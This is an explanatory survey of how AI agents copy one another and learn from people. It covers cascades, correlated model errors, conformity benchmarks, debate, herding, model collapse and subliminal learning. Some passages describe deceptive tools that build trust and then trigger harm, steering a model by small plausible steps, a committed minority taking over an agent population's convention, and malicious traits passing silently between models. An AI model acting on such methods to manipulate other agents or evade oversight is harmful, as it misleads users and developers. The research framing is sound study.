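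An agent that rejects a false result still needs an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter caught nearly all the misleading results, but the agent's answers improved only modestly. With Llama 3.1, which scored 2.9 without information, the filter made its answers worse. This is the same trade-off as in cultural evolution, since an agent that can't work anything out for itself gains little from knowing that its source is wrong.

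### Tools that mislead on purpose

A tool's owner can also design it to exploit an agent's trust, much as anyone can profit from a population that copies without checking. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave normally for several calls and cause harm only when the agent takes a particular final action. This defeats the rule "copy sources that have proved reliable", because the good record is part of the deception. No single message need look suspicious, so the paper recommends judging the final action in light of the whole interaction. Its best detector let through 4% of harmful actions and blocked 5% of harmless ones. But on unfamiliar kinds of cases, the method's score, which penalises both errors, fell from 84 to 57 out of 100.

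## What happens when AI agents copy one another?

AI agents that copy one another usually end up agreeing, but their agreement is often much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents. A group can outperform its typical member if its members make different mistakes. Copying makes their mistakes more alike, and instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes even before they see each other's answers.

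### How a cascade starts

In 1992 Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible agents can settle on a wrong answer even though they have more than enough information between them to find the right one. Suppose agents choose in turn between two options. Each has a private signal that is right two times in three, and each sees what earlier agents chose but not their signals. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) sets out the steps for agents who compare two items:

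1. The first agent follows its own signal, so its choice reveals that signal.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own signal. Either way, its choice reveals its signal too.
3. If the first two disagreed, their signals cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they agreed, the third agent copies them even when its own signal points the other way, because two signals outweigh one.
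4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have copied regardless, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. It faces the same two signals and copies as well, and so does everyone after it.

This is an information cascade. The first two agents are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so one cascade in five is wrong. By the tenth agent, a cascade has begun in 98% of cases.

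The hundredth agent may see 99 nearly identical choices that together provide only two signals' worth of evidence. The group is right 80% of the time, however large it is, which is about as accurate as a majority vote of five agents who don't see each other's choices (79%). If 101 agents voted independently like this, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10,000.

*Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) notes that in some versions of the rule, an agent with balanced evidence chooses at random. The second agent's agreement with the first is then weaker evidence of its own signal, and the share of cascades that are wrong rises to two in seven.

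Each agent in a cascade makes the best choice it can with what it sees. As in Rogers' paradox, the harm comes from copiers failing to add information that others could use. A better-informed agent can end the cascade. The first two choices put the odds at four to one in favour of the popular option, so an agent whose signal is right more than 80% of the time should follow that signal, and its choice then gives later agents new information. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general form of this condition, which no agent meets in a group of identical agents with equally good evidence.

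Keeping a record of who has been right may not help either. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which informed agents are right 52% of the time and followers adopt the majority view of 11 others. When followers are few, they are right more often than the informed agents. As followers multiply, their accuracy falls towards 50%, because they mostly copy one another.

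De Courson and colleagues then let each follower score the agents it listened to and replace the one with the worst record. When 98% of the population were followers, they stopped listening to the informed agents, although informed agents were right more often. Nearly all followers made the same prediction, so their scores stayed close together. The scores of informed agents varied with luck, so an informed agent often had the lowest score. A rule of copying sources that have proved reliable can therefore fail even when every record is accurate.

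### What agreement among copies is worth

Agents that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth roughly this many independent agents:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent voters falls from n with no correlation to 1 with perfect correlation. Even a small correlation reduces it sharply. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

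The correlation between copies of one model can be far higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question.

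The copies answered each question independently, but their answers varied around the same wrong value. If the true figure is 1,000 and a model's answers cluster around 100,000, thirty copies will give a very precise estimate of 100,000.

Voting among copies of a model helps more when its mistakes vary from copy to copy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B alone got 76% of school maths problems right, and voting among three copies raised this to 88%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent. For the stronger GPT-4o mini, voting among three copies raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 94.0%, whereas independent errors would have given almost 99%. Most of its remaining mistakes were presumably ones that every copy tended to make.

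Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. So as models improve, a second model becomes less likely to catch the mistakes the first still makes.

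Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Comparable figures for human annotators on Kohli's three sets of questions ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for a typical judge over all questions. Their agreement therefore carried information, but independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

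A majority can even outvote the models that have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The best model got 90.5% right and the majority only 84.3%, because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

### One AI agent among scripted peers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with an answer they could see was wrong. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a target line, after seven to nine actors had answered aloud. On some trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer too about 32% of the time, but the rate fell to about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer.

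To run this kind of experiment on an AI model, researchers write the peers' answers into its prompt. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built an early benchmark of this kind, BenchForm, with 3,299 reasoning questions and six scripted peers. They tested 11 models. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the largest models of five families got wrong an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The average was 31.3% if the peers had answered earlier questions correctly.

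Peers with a bad record caused more errors. When peers gave wrong answers in earlier rounds and the right one in the last, the models got wrong 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to doubt their peers and so rejecting the right answer when the peers gave it. Nobody had told the models which earlier answers were wrong, so any distrust came from their own assessment. But an unreliable source's agreement with an agent's private answer is a poor reason to abandon that answer, especially when there are several options to choose from.

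Newer models still conform, but this depends heavily on how plausible their peers' answer is. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled a gap in each of ten sentences 100 times. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna's most common word was "relentless". The models then chose between words from a list, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the less popular word of a pair.

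When ten peers picked a word that wasn't the model's favourite but that it often used, the model's rate of choosing that word rose by 49 percentage points on average. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a quite different meaning. Asch's participants, by contrast, often endorsed an answer they could see was wrong.

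Several words can fit a sentence, so a model that switches between two of its own top choices hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The result resembles "copy when uncertain". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that it also suggests a way to manipulate a model, by leading it to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps.

The effect grew as the number of peers rose from one to five, but changed by less than three points between five and ten. This leveling off would make sense if the peers were copies of one another, since ten copies provide little more evidence than five. It makes less sense if the peers are independent, and the prompt gave the models no reason to think they were copies.

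In Asch's experiments, the group's unanimity affected conformity more than its size did. BenchForm's results on unanimity are mixed. When only three of the six peers gave the group's answer, Llama 3 70B's error rate with previously unreliable peers fell from 70% to 33%. But in one version of the test, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's error rate from about 30% to 40%.

### Peers of one's own kind

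People conform more to those they see as belonging to their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether models do the same. They gave 12 open models nine kinds of task and showed them seven peers who all chose the same wrong answer. Labels either put the peers in an arbitrary "Group Blue" or "Group Green", called them AI assistants or humans, or named their model family. The table compares the average results with those of a 1990 experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues.

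| Who gives the wrong answer | People who conform | Models that answer immediately | Models that reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Peers from the same group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Peers from another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The labels moved models in the same direction as people, but by much less. Reasoning before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers and removed most of the effect of the labels. (The tasks differed, so the direction of each change is a better guide than its size.)

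Meaningless labels had some of the largest effects. A wrong majority persuaded models 16.4% of the time when it came from their own colour group, but only 4.2% when it came from the other. Human peers were an exception, as models followed them about as often as unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded deference to people, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human.

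Models also followed a majority from their own family more often (16.4%) than a majority of GPT models (6.9%). If anything, the evidence on shared errors suggests they should do the reverse. Models from the same family are likely to make the same errors, so their agreement adds little, while a different family may add information that a model's own family lacks.

An ally who gave the correct answer made Asch's participants less likely to conform, but did not protect models in the same way. Conformity barely changed when the ally came from the same group as the wrong majority. It rose to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other group. The majority seems to have become more persuasive because the correct answer came from the other group.

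Claims of trustworthiness had a similar influence. Models conformed to peers that gave wrong answers in 19.6% of cases when Soffer and colleagues described those peers as "safety-aligned", and in 6.2% when they described them as not aligned. Using such a label would be reasonable if it were reliable, but in a system without identity checks any agent can claim to be safety-aligned.

### Do debates make groups more accurate?

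Experiments with scripted peers can measure how easily one agent defers to others, but not how often a group reaches a wrong answer, because peers in a real group are often right and can change their own answers. To study groups, researchers run live debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) points out that an agent may change its answer in a debate merely because it was asked to reconsider, rather than to conform. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared debates with a control in which the same agents reconsidered just as often without seeing each other's answers. Each group consisted of three copies of one small open model.

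Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over a simple vote on the agents' first answers. Debate also made all three agents agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did. When two agents gave the same first answer and the group ended up unanimous, it chose that answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

In a longer test of twelve rounds, nearly all groups that started divided became unanimous. By the formula above, the three agents were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. The group's answer was no worse than a vote's, but anyone who treated three matching answers as three separate confirmations would have been far too confident.

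Many agents seem to have changed their answer before reasoning about it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answer, right after they had read their peers' messages and before they wrote any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% already favoured the answer they would eventually give, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer without reading any peers' messages. The reasoning they went on to write must often have justified a choice they had already made.

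Mixed teams can lose more accuracy. Wynn and colleagues ran debates within ten three-agent teams, each a different combination of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Here are the results for three of the teams.

| Team | Task | Best member alone | Vote on first answers | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llamas | Common sense | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Three Llamas | Maths | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
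| One GPT, two Llamas | Common sense | 74.8% | 66.2% | 64.4% |
| One GPT, two Llamas | Maths | 93.2% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistrals | Common sense | 74.8% | 62.4% | 59.4% |
| One GPT, two Mistrals | Maths | 93.2% | 90.2% | 87.8% |

The three Llamas did better than one Llama after a debate, but they would have done better still by voting without debating. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions and raised it for six of the ten on maths. Many of the changes were small, and each estimate rests on repeated samples of 100 questions, but the pattern fits the prediction from models of critical learning that copying does less harm where a learner can check the answer. An agent can check a peer's arithmetic line by line but has less to check in an answer to a common-sense question.

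An agent that can check an answer may not do so. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debates among copies of a model with self-correction by agents working alone. On one set of hard maths problems, Ministral 3 8B gave up 70% of its correct answers after seeing its peers' reasoning. Teams of that model and teams of a Qwen model consistently did worse after debating than when their agents worked alone, even in conditions where individual agents corrected more mistakes than they adopted.

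Debate can help most when the majority starts out wrong, and agents differ greatly in how they handle this. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time with every model tested. Some models did clearly better than others only when the majority was wrong.

### Too little deference to experts

Some groups fail because their members don't defer enough to the best-informed member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a team and let them talk for four rounds without assigning roles. In one task, adapted from research on human teams, the models had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht. One model had the experts' reasoning about every item.

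The teams did substantially worse than their expert member would have done alone, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. On five benchmarks, teams that included models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6% to 41% lower than their expert. Matching the expert is a demanding standard, because the expert could be a different member on each question. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

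Pappu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agents' tendency to compromise. The agents averaged expert and inexpert opinions instead of giving the expert's more weight, and larger teams did this more. But a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage, because averaging reduced its influence too.

Both these teams and the agents that gave up correct answers to their peers give too little weight to who is likely to be right. Still, when Batra and colleagues described a peer's track record as strong or poor, this influenced all three models more than whether the peer was a professor or an ordinary member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. So the models can use information about reliability, but in Pappu and colleagues' teams such information was not enough to make the agents follow the expert.

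### Herds and conventions

In larger populations, copying can decide what becomes popular. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. They gave AI agents the titles of 48 new songs. Each agent picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents had no information about the others. The rest were split into separate "worlds" of 720 agents and could see how many recommendations each song already had in their world.

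The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents. When agents judged the songs independently, each song had much the same popularity each time, but once agents could see the counts, different songs became hits in different worlds. For every model, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

People in Music Lab also followed the crowd, but in 15 of the 16 human worlds their later choices were closer to independent taste than their earlier ones. With the sorted list, the AI populations showed no such tendency on average. Their choices also differed from independent judgements about four times as much as people's did, though GPT-5 was close to the human level. The comparison is rough, because people listened to the songs and chose how many to try. Taste has no right answer, so these agents lost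 variety and predictability rather than accuracy.

In this experiment, more capable models herded less. In BenchForm, larger models also kept more of their correct answers under pressure. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues the opposite, reporting that large models agreed with the agents before them more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of their errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Agreement alone doesn't show that agents copied, because capable models often give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, without any contact. Hashemi and colleagues' comparison with independent choices is better evidence of copying.

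Sometimes agents just need to agree. For example, they can use any name for a shared file as long as they all use the same one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that populations of language models can develop such conventions without anyone imposing them. According to Hashemi and colleagues, these populations also developed collective biases, and a committed minority could change the convention for everyone.

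A simple calculation shows how a small minority can do this. Suppose everyone uses name A except for a share c of agents who always use name B. Every other agent repeatedly looks at three agents at random and adopts the name that most of them use. If a share x currently uses B, the share in the next round is

c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

Under this rule, the tipping point is a committed minority of one ninth of the population, or about 11%. If the minority is 10%, B spreads to one agent in six and then stops. If it is 12%, B keeps spreading until everybody uses it, so someone who controls 12% of the agents can eventually choose the name for all of them. The threshold would differ for agents that copy in another way.

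## What happens when people and AI systems keep learning from each other?

In simulations, a population can rely heavily on an AI that only passes on what people already know and end up no better informed than before. People become better informed on average if they check the AI's answers or if the AI makes new discoveries, and can become less informed if using the AI makes them worse at learning. AI systems also learn from one another's output, which can erase rare knowledge and pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data.

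### An AI in Rogers' population

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to Rogers' model. In that model, copying spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody copied. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. At each step, people with the best behaviour ("adapted" people) survive with probability 0.93, and everyone else with probability 0.85. New people replace those who die and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

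At each step, people can learn individually, copy a random person or ask the AI. Individual learning works 62.7% of the time, after subtracting a small penalty for using it, while copying and asking have no penalty. The AI then learns from everybody, so its chance of being right equals the share of people who were adapted at the end of the previous step.

Average adaptation settled at about 0.58, the same as when everyone learned individually. Making the AI cheaper or more reliable relative to copying people did not change this. (The paper's formula doesn't explain the mixture of learners in the simulations. With the stated values, it gives copiers at most 0.54, so copying would never spread. The result therefore rests on the simulations.)

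This AI doesn't help because it is no better informed than a random person. A real AI might instead give the most common answer. If there are two possible behaviours and each of 1,000 people independently has a 58% chance of finding the right one, the majority is almost certain to be right. But when the right behaviour changes, such an AI would still recommend the old one. If everyone who doesn't learn individually follows the AI, most people can adopt the new behaviour only if about 80% or more learn individually, because so many individual learners fail to find it. With fewer individual learners, the AI would never switch.

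### Checking, updating and losing skill

Collins and colleagues tried letting people use the AI only when it was likely to do better than individual learning. People relied on it much less, but average adaptation stayed the same.

Critical learning did raise the average. If the AI is right 58% of the time, people who check its answer, and learn on their own when it fails, are right 84% of the time. The AI then learns from these people, so its advice improves too. If we ignore deaths, the share of people who are right settles at 99% when the world changes in 1% of steps and at 77% when it changes in half of them. This again assumes that people can tell whether an answer worked.

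The AI didn't have to update at every step, but updating too rarely lowered the average, especially in a fast-changing world. Collins and colleagues also let the AI learn individually, as a real system might by running code or taking actions. This raised the average substantially if learning took few resources and the AI was usually right. If learning took few resources but the AI was often wrong, the population was worse off unless people checked the AI's answers.

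In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI reduced a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. When people could copy only the AI, average adaptation fell below the level critical learners reached without this penalty. When they could also copy other people, which took more effort but did not weaken their own learning, the population gradually shifted to copying people and stayed well adapted. The 10% penalty is an assumption, so the simulation shows how losing skill could affect a population but not how much skill real users lose.

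### Matching learners to sources

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, avoided the paradox by directing each learner to a suitable source, or "orchestration". Their population had 1,000 people and three AI systems. One AI learned from people who had just copied, another from people who had just learned individually, and the third from everyone. Average adaptation rose from 0.578 with random choices among these sources to 0.926 with an orchestrator that tracked the expected performance of every person and learning method, even though people could copy only near neighbours and one AI was always unavailable.

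The orchestrator needs to find out which source was right, which is often the hard part in practice. It also needs sources that differ. Bhatt and colleagues show that if all sources are equally accurate on every kind of question and cost the same, choosing between them is no better than picking at random. An orchestrator would therefore gain little from choosing between copies of one model.

They also tested orchestration on 80 people answering maths questions. Participants could answer alone or hand a question to an AI or to another person, but they could not overrule the answer they got back. People in an earlier trial had got about 60% right without help. Participants got 58% right when they chose freely which source to use, and around 61% when they were given suggestions. The score rose to 65.2% when participants who got a question wrong alone also had to hand over the next question of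 that difficulty.

The AI was better than the average person only on the hardest questions, so an average participant who always chose the more accurate source would have scored about 62%. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gain may have come from participants taking more care. Participants also lost points when they handed over a question, so under the game's scoring, an average participant should have answered every question alone.

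### How training on AI output loses rare cases

AI systems also learn from each other when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains why rare cases disappear first.

Suppose one medical report in 1,000 mentions a certain disease. A model learns this frequency exactly and then writes 1,000 reports to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it from these reports. If every model trains only on 1,000 reports from the previous model, the chance that the disease has vanished after ten rounds is about 84%. For a disease that starts in one report in 100, the chance is about 18%. Biologists call this process drift, in which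 rare variants die out by chance when each generation copies a limited sample of the last.

Real models also make errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text that its predecessor had written. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely words the model is choosing among when it predicts real text. Perplexity began at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

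Such a loss could make important findings disappear from medical records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained each generation of a model only on radiology reports written by the previous generation. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample. The models also became more confident about their own text while getting worse at predicting real notes. Producing more synthetic text did not help, but adding real data and filtering out poor text preserved much of the variety.

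These experiments mostly discard the old data, which developers have little reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new text to everything collected so far. In small language models, error rose with each round when the data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated. The paper also proves that, in a simple statistical model, the error after ten rounds is ten times that of the first round if the data are replaced, but at most 1.55 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the first-round error, however many rounds follow.

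A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating data, the generated faces still lost details such as glasses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider catastrophic collapse unlikely under realistic conditions but also expect some loss of rare cases. They found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, which partly explains why researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse.

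Real data play much the same role as individual learners in Rogers' model, because they bring in information that did not come from copying. But old data protect only against drift. A complete archive of human text from 2020 would preserve information about rare diseases known at the time but contain nothing about a disease discovered since. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data also does not make models better from one round to the next. Improvement requires new information or some way to select the better outputs.

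### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal. Students trained on number sequences from a teacher that gave malicious answers also became more likely to give such answers.

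According to Cloud, training a student to resemble its teacher in one way tends to make it resemble the teacher in others. In these experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when the two networks were very similar, such as two versions of one base model. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the data still contained meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers can't match them to the traits.

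The signal can be fairly simple. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a sequence. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Tang and colleagues also found that the effect can pass between different models, though it is usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the typical increase in preference in those cases.

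| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Typical rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

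Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. To save computing power, developers often train a small add-on to a model, called a low-rank adapter, instead of changing all the model's parameters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest in adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also weakened or vanished when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters.

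In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the speed of learning separately for each adapter size and found instead that models with the smallest adapters picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a model with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model whose weights were all trained. But training all the weights also passed on the trait when there was much more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the effect in Pythia models trained this way. So adapters make subliminal learning much easier but are not necessary for it.

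Useful skills can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after learning from a more capable teacher's answers to general instructions. In one set-up, its accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model barely improved.

Subliminal learning is harder to guard against than ordinary false answers. A critical learner can reject a claim that turns out to be wrong, but checking a sequence of numbers for errors would not reveal the teacher's preference for owls. Developers would have to test the student's behaviour as well as its training data, and know which traits to look for.

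### Is this cultural evolution?

In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. They argued that intelligent machines are changing how new cultural variants arise, how they spread and which ones survive. The comparison with cultural evolution works well for model collapse, where the mathematics of drift applies directly, but less well for subliminal learning. A model can pick up a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers from a model that has it, whereas a person who copies numbers from an owl lover does not start to love owls. The transfer also depends heavily on how closely the two models are related, which makes it look more like inheritance than learning.

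Selection also differs, because developers decide which data to keep and which model to release. A harmful trait can therefore last for as long as their tests fail to detect it, or disappear in a single update. The simulated AI also learns equally from everyone in a world with one best behaviour. Real training data, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, represent some groups far better than others, so an average can hide who benefits.

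Cultural evolution helps explain how an AI that makes most people better at a task can slow progress. Suppose learners copy the most skilled person and fall five points short on average, but the best learner does 7.5 points better than that average. The best learner then beats the old expert by 2.5 points and becomes the person the next generation copies. If an AI halves both the average shortfall and the spread between learners, the average learner immediately gains 2.5 points, but the best learner now improves on the previous expert by only 1.25 points each generation. By the fourth generation, the average learner is better in a population without the AI. An AI that reduces the shortfall by 20% and the spread by only 5% avoids the slowdown, because the best learner then improves by about 3.1 points each generation. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) uses these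 percentages to compare AI that replaces people's learning with AI that supports it, and also finds that replacement can bring a larger early gain but slower progress later.

The biggest problem with treating AI systems as copiers is that they also make discoveries. They run experiments, test programs and find proofs that a computer can check, which makes them partly individual learners. In Collins and colleagues' simulations, an AI of this kind raised the population's average as long as it could learn on its own easily and reliably. That is easier in mathematics than in radiology, where confirming a diagnosis may take months or an operation. If the models are right, repeated training on AI output should do less damage in fields where a program can check each answer before it enters the training data.

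## Can an AI system learn to defer selectively?

An AI system can learn to defer selectively, to some extent, if it has information about which sources are likely to be right. Several methods have made models both keep more of their right answers and accept more good corrections. Telling a model to trust itself more mostly makes it ignore everyone, including sources that are right. Methods that rely on a source's past behaviour can also fail if the source changes.

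### Resistance and Receptivity

An experiment with only wrong sources can't distinguish a selective model from a stubborn one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) therefore tested 23 models with both right and wrong peers in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model first answered every question alone, then answered again after reading that four other AI assistants agreed on a different answer. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the answers attributed to these assistants.

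Resistance is the share of correct private answers that a model keeps when its peers give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong private answers that it corrects when its peers give the right one.

A group that unanimously gave a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It overturned 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. Lucky guesses explain some of the reversals on the multiple-choice tests, but even among correct answers that the models had kept when a single peer was wrong, the group overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

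The models deferred more on tests where they were less accurate alone. From MMLU to GPQA to SimpleQA, average Resistance fell from 75% to 41% to 18%, while Receptivity rose from 60% to 70% to 94%. This is the sensible strategy of "copy when uncertain". However, on the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, models that were more accurate alone kept more of their right answers but also tended to accept fewer corrections.

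Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of making the models less conformist. The table shows the average change on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Method | What changes in the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | Ignore how the others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
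| Empowered Persona | You are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods require an immediate answer, and none raised both quantities on any of the three tests. On a graph, they lie close to a single downward-sloping line. Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo had designed to avoid this trade-off, also fell on the line.

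Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Based on the MMLU figures, Reflection improves accuracy only if the peers are right in fewer than about a third of the disagreements in which one side is right. A developer who measured only Resistance would think Reflection was the best of the six.

### Why an instruction isn't enough

This example shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose peers wrongly contradict 100 of a model's right answers and correctly contradict 100 of its wrong ones. The model is sure of 60 of those right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, fairly sure of 30 of each, and guessed the rest. The last two columns give its accuracy if the peers are right in 30% or 70% of disagreements.

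| When the model keeps its answer | Resistance | Receptivity | Peers right in 30% | Peers right in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when sure | 60% | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| When sure, and half the time when fairly sure | 75% | 65% | 72% | 68% |
| When sure or fairly sure | 90% | 50% | 78% | 62% |
| When sure, or when fairly sure and a check supports it | 84% | 74% | 81% | 77% |

The first three rules differ only in how sure the model has to be. Telling the model to be more independent moves it from one of these rules to the next, which helps when its peers are bad and hurts when they are good. If the model meets both kinds of peer equally often, all three rules give 70%.

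The last rule does better because it uses new information. The model checks the answers it is fairly sure of by a method that is right 80% of the time and doesn't depend on the peers. If the check were right only half the time, it would add no information, and the result would match the second row.

Knowing how reliable the peers are would also help. A model that used the third rule with bad peers and the first with good ones would average 76%, even without a check.

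Dan Sperber and colleagues made a similar argument about people in a 2010 paper on epistemic vigilance, meaning alertness to being misinformed. As Hussain and Nielbo summarise it, people who depend on communication can't protect themselves by becoming harder to persuade about everything, because they would then also reject what is worth learning. In 1965 Richard Willis distinguished independence, or judging each claim on its merits, from anticonformity, or refusing to change one's mind, though the two look the same when the group is always wrong.

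### Checks that don't depend on the source

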